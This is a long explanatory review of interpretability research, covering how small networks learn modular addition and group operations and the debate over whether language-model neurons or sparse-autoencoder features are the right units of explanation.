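Since the symbols are arbitrary, a network can only learn the pattern in the table. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) have the same table once the symbols are renamed, so training on the table cannot distinguish the two operations. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found an early clue to its method. The numbers were arranged in a ring, with each one joined to the number that is 8 greater.

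### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues found that their network treats each number as an angle. It does this at several "frequencies", whole numbers k that set how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The method has four steps:

1. For each frequency k, turn a into the angle 2πka/113 and b into the angle 2πkb/113, where 2π is a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
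2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 if it is wrong.
4. Add up the scores from the different frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

An angle returns to the start after a full turn, and taking a remainder does the same to a number, so the network never has to divide or check whether the sum has gone over 112.

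The same method works on an ordinary clock. To add 7 and 8 modulo 12 with k = 1, turn them into 210° and 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities give a combined cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a combined sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the angle 90°, or three hours' worth of turning. The right answer, 3, scores 1. But 4 scores 0.87, and so does 2, so a little noise in the calculation could change the result. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, helps:

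| Answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

Adding the frequency k = 5 increases the right answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. At k = 5, neighbouring numbers are almost half a turn apart, so wrong answers that score nearly as well as the right one at one frequency score badly at the other.

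With 113 numbers on the circle, the problem is much worse. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5, compared with 1.4 for an answer wrong by 8 and 2.6 for one wrong by 16.

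### How well the formula fits

The numbers 0 to 112 allow 56 different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues split the network's starting code for each number into waves, they found only six frequencies present to any real extent, and later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The network scores every possible answer to every possible sum, which gives about 1.4 million scores. The formula with five cosines, each with a fitted strength, explained 95% of the variation in these scores.

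A formula can fit well without describing what the network does, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the network. They then measured its loss, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the right answer, on unseen sums. Guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.7.

| Change | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
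| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the output scores with the five-cosine formula | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the five frequencies from what the neurons pass on | 5.3 |

The third and fourth rows are the most convincing. Putting the formula in the network's place made the answers better, when it should have made them worse if the formula were only a rough summary of a more complicated method. The 5% of variation that the formula leaves out therefore seems to be mostly noise. Without the five frequencies, the network did worse than guessing.

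Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. One of them used 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which the main network used. So we shouldn't expect every network that can add to have "frequency-14 neurons", even though the formula has the same form in all of them.

### What happened during the wait

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back to copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did using only those frequencies. They also measured how badly each copy did on the training sums with those frequencies removed, which shows how much it still relied on memory.

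The network did not use the five frequencies during the first 1,400 passes. Between then and pass 9,400, removing them hurt its performance on the training sums more and more, so it was gradually switching methods even on questions it had already memorised. Its ordinary test scores did not show this change. They jumped later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering.

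The likely cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. A weight then stays large only if reducing the error keeps pushing it back up. Memorising and the circular method both answer the training sums, but the circular method does it with smaller weights, so it gradually replaces memorising. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a test of this explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023). If the explanation is right, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising when it is trained on too few examples, and theirs did.

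Weight decay may not be essential, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks never made the jump without it or some similar pressure, but Power and colleagues trained their million-step example without weight decay. Networks can also learn a rule without the long wait. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated the wait on arithmetic-like tasks and produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules.

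*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extends the idea of hidden progress to simpler networks, without attention, including some trained on so many wrong labels that they answered only 0.4% of questions correctly. Each neuron in these networks still followed a rough wave, and the waves were lined up as the method requires. The researchers built an idealised network with clean waves in the same positions, and it answered 95.8% correctly. The original network therefore contained much of the solution, but the researchers could supply the clean waves only because they already knew what the solution looks like.

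Nanda and colleagues' measurements have the same limitation. They use frequencies known only from the finished network, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in the network's design leads to a different method. They called Nanda's method the clock. Its second step multiplies cosines and sines, which an attention layer can do because it weights one part of the input by an amount that depends on another. When Zhong and colleagues held the weighting constant, so that the layer could only add its inputs, the network still learned to add perfectly, this time modulo 59.

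This network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°, so the halfway point is at 225°, slightly inside the circle. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3. Their halfway point is at 45°, on the opposite side of the circle, and doubling that gives 90° too. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, which is why the method is called "pizza".

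The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, though the answers should be 8 and 10. The formula for the scores shows the weakness:

score at frequency k = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus, which is 59 in these networks. The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, and shrinks to zero when they are opposite. The second factor is the clock's score.

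Both networks were always right, so, as with Quine's two grammars, no one could distinguish their methods from the answers alone. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked at the scores behind the answers. They cut the pizza network down to one frequency at a time and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. With one frequency, the pizza network was 33% accurate and failed where the pizza formula predicts. With three, it was 91% accurate, while the standard network was 100% accurate.

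Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with designs between these two, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as they gave attention more influence. Some networks seemed to use both. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that had learned the task perfectly passed a strict test for circular codes, compared with 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these networks for later study.

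#### Inside the neurons

Both papers left a gap in the middle. They described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but nobody had explained how the neurons turn one into the other. For the pizza network, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons carry out a kind of numerical integration. This is the schoolbook way of finding the area under a curve, by filling it with thin rectangles and adding them up. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The exact area is

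∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

with φ running once around the circle. ReLU is the neurons' usual step of turning negative numbers into zero. If s is the halfway angle and t is the angle of a possible answer, the right-hand side is the clock's score. The doubling of the angle comes from the neurons' weights, since each neuron's outgoing wave is shifted by twice as much as its incoming one. With the actual neurons in place of an infinite number of them, the result is off by only 3–5%.

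Yip and colleagues also found that the overall scores of their pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which is strongest where the pizza method fails and compensates for that failure. Cutting the network down to one frequency, as Zhong and colleagues had done, would remove most of this correction. The pizza formula describes the main mechanism correctly but leaves out the correction.

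### One algorithm or several?

The dispute then turned to whether these were different methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all carry out one abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an ancient result about recovering a number from its remainders. Each remainder narrows the possibilities until one number is left. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

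The frequencies narrow the possibilities in a similar way. In the 12-hour example, the best-scoring answers are 2, 3 and 4 at k = 1, and 3, 8 and 10 at k = 5. Only 3 is in both groups. These groups are less tidy than true remainders, so the researchers call the procedure "approximate". But it works even when the modulus is a prime number like 113, which has no smaller factors to divide by.

The theory makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n. There is at least a probability ρ that the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

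m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With an even chance and a lead of one tenth, four frequencies are enough for n = 113, and 12 are enough for n = 1,000,000. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many different moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The exception was that one-layer networks with neither attention nor a learned starting code for each number used about n/2 frequencies. Adding a second layer or a learned code sharply reduces the number, and the researchers don't know why.

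In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined all the neurons of one frequency together in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The inputs to those neurons formed a filled disc, as in a pizza network, where a clock should have had only the rim. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. This is good evidence that the two networks are more alike than they first seemed. But it concerns the neurons' inputs, and the networks may still differ in later steps, since Zhong and colleagues found a clear difference in the final scores.

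Whether this counts as one algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. The comparison is fair, and a description that covers every network helps someone know what to look for in the next one. But it doesn't replace the more detailed descriptions, because only the pizza formula predicts which sums a cut-down network will get wrong.

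### The same argument about permutations

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of things that combine under certain rules. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Researchers also trained small networks to combine these rearrangements, and disagreed about what they had found.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks turn each element of a group into a matrix (a grid of numbers that rotates or reflects space) and multiply the matrices. The clock would then be the simplest case, since its matrices are rotations. Their account explained 95–99% of the variation in the scores for modular addition, but only 59% for one network trained on rearrangements of five objects.

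Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons had only a few distinct levels of input. Each level matched a coset, one of the equal-sized batches into which a group can be divided. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they send the first object gives five batches of 24. If one rearrangement sends the first object to third place, and the next sends whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination sends the first object to fifth place. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer without any matrices.

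Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The networks had learned a small set of points in space, such as five evenly spaced points for the five objects, and the matrices only rearrange these points. Both earlier accounts were partly right, since the networks contained both the matrices and the batches. Each account had seemed well supported when it came out, so a well-supported account of a newly discovered circuit in a much larger network may also be only partly right.

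### Measuring an explanation by what it can prove

To show that their account was better than the other two, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. This figure must never be too high, even if the explanation is false, so the program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a high accuracy with a short proof.

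Gross and colleagues tried to fully recover the rule learned by 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
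| Use the network's separate pathways, and the fact that order doesn't matter | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second proof gives up less than five points of accuracy and is about four million times shorter, so the knowledge it uses is clearly useful. The third proof uses more knowledge but guarantees a lower accuracy, because the full explanation is only approximately true of the network and the proof has to allow for every difference between the two. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely, as expected if the method measures what it is meant to measure.

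*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends these proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. An explanation that lists every answer is accurate but saves no work, and a simple explanation guarantees nothing if it is wrong. For rearrangements of five objects, Wu and colleagues' explanation gave a proof three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations.

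However, a poor guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Every part of a network has small irregularities that no explanation covers. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add to the error, and the effect builds up from part to part. With Yip and colleagues' rectangles, the true error was 3–5%, but without trying every input they could only prove that it was below 48–70%. They took this as a sign that they did not completely understand the integration, since they had no short argument for why the errors cancel.

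### Why this case could be solved

Nobody designed the circular method or put it into the network. The trainers supplied sums and answers, and most people who can do the sums would never think of using cosines. Researchers still can't fully explain why training finds this method. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it ends up with. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such accounts assume from the start that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Waves can do modular addition, but that doesn't explain why training arrives at them.

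The researchers had advantages that they would not have with most networks. This one was tiny and performed only one task, so they could check any idea against all 12,769 possible inputs. They also knew exactly what the right answer was, and the mathematics of waves on a circle was about two centuries old. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and other researchers were still correcting and extending it almost three years later. The periodic patterns in the weights were easy to recognise because mathematicians already had a name for them. If a network had learned an equally simple method that was unknown to mathematics, its weights might have looked like noise.

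## What are the parts of a language model's rules?

Researchers could make sense of the modular-addition network's weights only after splitting them into waves, because the network's rule is about angles, not individual weights. To find any rule in a network, researchers have to know what in the network stands for the things the rule is about. In the rule "If the bead is convex, the chick is male," those things are beads and convexity.

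The wrong choice of units can make a simple rule look complicated. Suppose a decision depends only on x, but the network has one neuron whose activation is x + y and another whose activation is x − y. Someone who studies one neuron at a time will find that both affect the decision and that both respond to y, which is irrelevant. Adding the two activations gives 2x, which recovers the simple rule. Large language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so nobody can try all the combinations by hand.

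Some researchers treat a network's neurons as the units of its rules. Others look for features, which are properties of the input that a network may represent as directions in the space of its activations. One feature can therefore involve many neurons. By 2023 much of the field had given up on neurons as units, but in late 2026 several groups went back to them.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

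InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons make circuits hard to understand. If this one feeds into a later neuron that detects pets, the connection makes sense for cats, but it isn't clear what the connection does when the image shows a car.

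Neurons in language models were even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, based on text that activated the neuron. They then tested how well each explanation alone could predict the neuron's activations. The explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. That year, a rater for Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored neurons from a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

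The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features that are present by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. Any two of the three directions overlap by this amount.

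| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later neurons turn negative readings into zero, A is read correctly when it occurs alone. When A and B are both present, each reads at half its strength, and when all three features are present, they all read as zero. The trick works only for features that rarely occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 1% of the cases where any is present. That rises to 57% if each is present half the time.

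In a larger space, such as one of 1,000 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a network could fit in far more than 1,000 features with little interference. It is less clear how many features real networks fit in. As *what are polysemantic neurons* points out, the usual mathematical estimate covers storing features but not computing with them.

Superposition would make single neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first of the two numbers is positive for A and negative for B and C, but this grouping is arbitrary, because the network would work just as well if the whole arrangement were rotated by any angle.

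A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Two neurons with activations x + y and x − y each mix two features, but the network has no more features than neurons. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single property that the researcher doesn't recognise. A comment on the same post gives the example of a direction that tracks a system's entropy. The texts that activate it might seem to have nothing in common to someone who has never studied thermodynamics.

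### Looking for features instead

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes a list of activations, x, and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each f is the strength of that feature, which cannot be negative. The constant b is the same for every input. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training minimises

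loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term measures how badly the sum reconstructs the original activations. The other term penalizes every active feature, so that the autoencoder uses only a few at a time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder learns its features during training, without anyone specifying them in advance.

The penalty also distorts what the autoencoder finds. If the dictionary consists of the three directions above and λ = 0.1, using the entries for A and B at full strength when both are present incurs a penalty of 0.2. A new entry for the combination, (0.5, 0.87), would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of 0.1. Training therefore favours a separate entry for any pair of features that often occur together, even if the network handles them separately.

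Even so, the early results were exciting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median feature scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median neuron scored 0. The model had only 512 neurons. *The Story So Far* describes one of its features, which represented God. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature enough, the model generated claims that it was the bridge. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, had already called superposition "primarily an engineering problem", though *what are polysemantic neurons* notes that others, such as Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical. Researchers also used features to build attribution graphs, which trace how one part of a model affects another.

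However, the autoencoders left a lot out. To measure how much, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model to about the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Raising a model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power when it is already low.

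In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A plain linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it had not seen in training. Probes that could use only a handful of the autoencoder's features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. If the autoencoder had found the units in which the model represents harm, a few of them should have been enough to detect it.

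Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained networks. This may be because text already has plenty of structure, and a random network preserves much of it. Heap and colleagues thought some features from trained networks clearly came from learned computation. But we can't tell which ones from the usual average scores, so finding many sensible-looking features is weak evidence about how a model works.

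The reasoning behind this approach also has a gap. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates the claim that networks represent features as directions from the claim that people can understand those features, and either could be true without the other. Autoencoders are still popular, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, hosts recent ones for the Gemma and Qwen families.

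### Was the classic evidence a misreading?

Nick Cammarata helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic neurons and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had made a mistake, that most neurons are readable as they are, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

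He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This is plausible, but finding an explanation after the fact is weak evidence that it is right, because most pairs of objects have some shape in common and a person who expects to find a link will usually find one.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same capacity and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, this change shouldn't have helped. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller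 versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition predicts.

The improved architecture may explain another result that seems to count against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, another early image network, and found that the main directions in which its activations vary gave better explanations than its neurons did. The same comparison on Cammarata's retrained network would be useful.

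Cammarata also revisits the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah then thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

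He thinks many of the remaining oddities come from neurons that start by detecting one pattern and gradually extend to others. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were arbitrary.

#### What the 90% figure counts

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" do one main job, sometimes with closely related minor ones. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and the auditors could not yet explain the other 2–4%.

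A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the simple neurons described earlier, the activation is never negative, but many current models calculate it from two sums over the neuron's inputs, a gate g and a second value u:

activation = u × g / (1 + e^(−g))

If g is 2, the activation is 5.3 when u is 3 and −5.3 when u is −3. When g is negative, the gate is nearly closed and the activation usually stays small. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A positive activation pushes the stream in the direction of w and a negative one pushes it the opposite way, so looking at the two signs separately is reasonable.

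The increase from 1.7% to 90% presumably comes partly from better tools and models and partly from an easier standard. The 2023 figure counted neurons for which one short explanation could predict most of the variation in activation, while the 2026 figure counts half-neurons with one main job.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on the auditor's cutoff for weak activations. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations looked unrelated until he noticed that the next word was "boat". His tool had missed this because it checked only earlier words. He thinks people should treat the 90% as a rough indication.

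Weak activations may also have their own meanings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation. If so, someone who examined only a neuron's strongest activations would think it simpler than it is.

### Testing neurons on one model

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. In November, his colleagues at Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts. For each token, a router selects a few of these experts, while one shared expert is always on.

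Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations matter. For every token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. They reasonably call this increase modest, but Bushnaq's warning about small-looking losses applies here. An average can also hide rare cases where the weak activations matter a lot.

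They then traced, for each time a neuron fired, which earlier neurons had made it fire and how later ones used its output. They grouped together the occasions on which these connections were similar, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

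AI agents experimented with the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Switching the neuron off damages the model, and putting in the predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
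- A model used the description to write text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% accuracy is the least impressive of these results. Random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado, so a vague description such as "American places" would do well on this test. It would do much worse at separating Colorado from Utah. A judge with 95% accuracy would also raise many false alarms for a neuron that seldom fires. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, the judge would flag about 5,090 of 100,000 passages. The neuron would have fired in only 95 of those.

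Repairing 73% of the damage is harder, because the prediction has to get the strength roughly right as well as the topic. The written text is also good evidence, because a made-up link between unrelated triggers would not usually help anyone write a stronger trigger than any in 10 billion tokens. These tests mostly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found weaker ones harder to describe.

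testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. People want to understand models partly so that they can predict what will happen in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests trying nonsense, malicious prompts, strings that are known to make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose pattern the model must work out from the prompt. A neuron might have one clear job in ordinary text and a different one in these cases.

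#### Fewer neurons, or more?

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the same kind of test on 23 models, asking how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In dense models, which have no separate experts, the necessary share fell as the models got bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

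| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone trying to understand a model, the number of neurons probably matters more than the share, because nobody can read 286,000 neurons for each token, even if every one has a good label. But explaining one answer might require far fewer, because most of those neurons might not affect it.

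Goodfire's 7.8% also excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. Counting the shared expert, inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are needed.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert that receives mostly one kind of token will contain neurons that seem to respond only to that kind. In two other models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet checked this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

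In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released automatically generated descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored slightly better than human descriptions on Transluce's own tests. In November 2025 the lab showed that circuits built from neurons could be as small and as faithful as circuits built from autoencoder features. This earlier result makes Goodfire's claims more believable, since it came from a different group using different methods.

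### Reading what a neuron adds

Most of this research is about what makes a neuron fire. Researchers can also study how a neuron affects the rest of the model, but for that they need a lens, a tool that turns the list of numbers in a middle layer (its activations) into something readable. The oldest kind, the logit lens, treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, where the model converts them into a score for every possible next token. This ignores whatever the layers in between would have done.

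Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculate one between a middle layer and the final layer at many positions in many texts, then average them:

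scores for each token = U × J × h

Here h is the list of activations in the middle layer, J is the average Jacobian for that layer, and U is the model's usual conversion from final activations to token scores. Suppose that raising one activation in h by 0.1 raises the final score for "Texas" by 0.3 in one text, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third. On average, the score rises by 2 for each unit increase in that activation, so an activation of 0.5 adds 1 to the lens's score for "Texas".

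The lens can therefore show a concept that the model is using but hasn't written. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "Texas" might score highly in a middle layer even though the answer is "Austin". Gurnee and colleagues also changed these representations to check that they affected the model's reasoning. They found that the concepts a model is ready to put into words rest on a much larger amount of automatic processing, which the lens is not designed to show.

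Averaging also causes problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better than the original lens at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

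In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to read the fixed list of numbers that each neuron adds to the residual stream. They checked these readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Each neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

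One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John", whether the name refers to the author of the fourth Gospel or to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron, and not at its effect on the model's output, might call it polysemantic, because the texts cover both Bible study and computer security. Transluce's automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

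So the 1% doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several meanings of "monosemantic", including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. The John neuron doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it arguably plays a single causal role. If someone used it to detect password cracking, it would also flag many Bible readers.

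Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which is one reason researchers had doubted that single neurons were useful units. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the unit for a fact may be a group of neurons, each of which can be understood on its own. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva also look for features in groups of neurons, partly because sparse autoencoders often do badly in tests of cause and effect.

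### Superposition somewhere else

Even if a model's neurons were readable, other parts of the model could still have superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons add to a stream of only 4,096 numbers per token, or 112 neurons for each number, so their outputs have to overlap. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise from interference, and that correcting it would probably not be worthwhile.

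This would explain much of the disagreement. Many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, where individual numbers have no obvious meaning and something has to separate the overlapping features. The neurons that read from the stream could still have clear functions. However, the argument covers only what well-trained networks with limited capacity are likely to do.

### How much would readable neurons explain?

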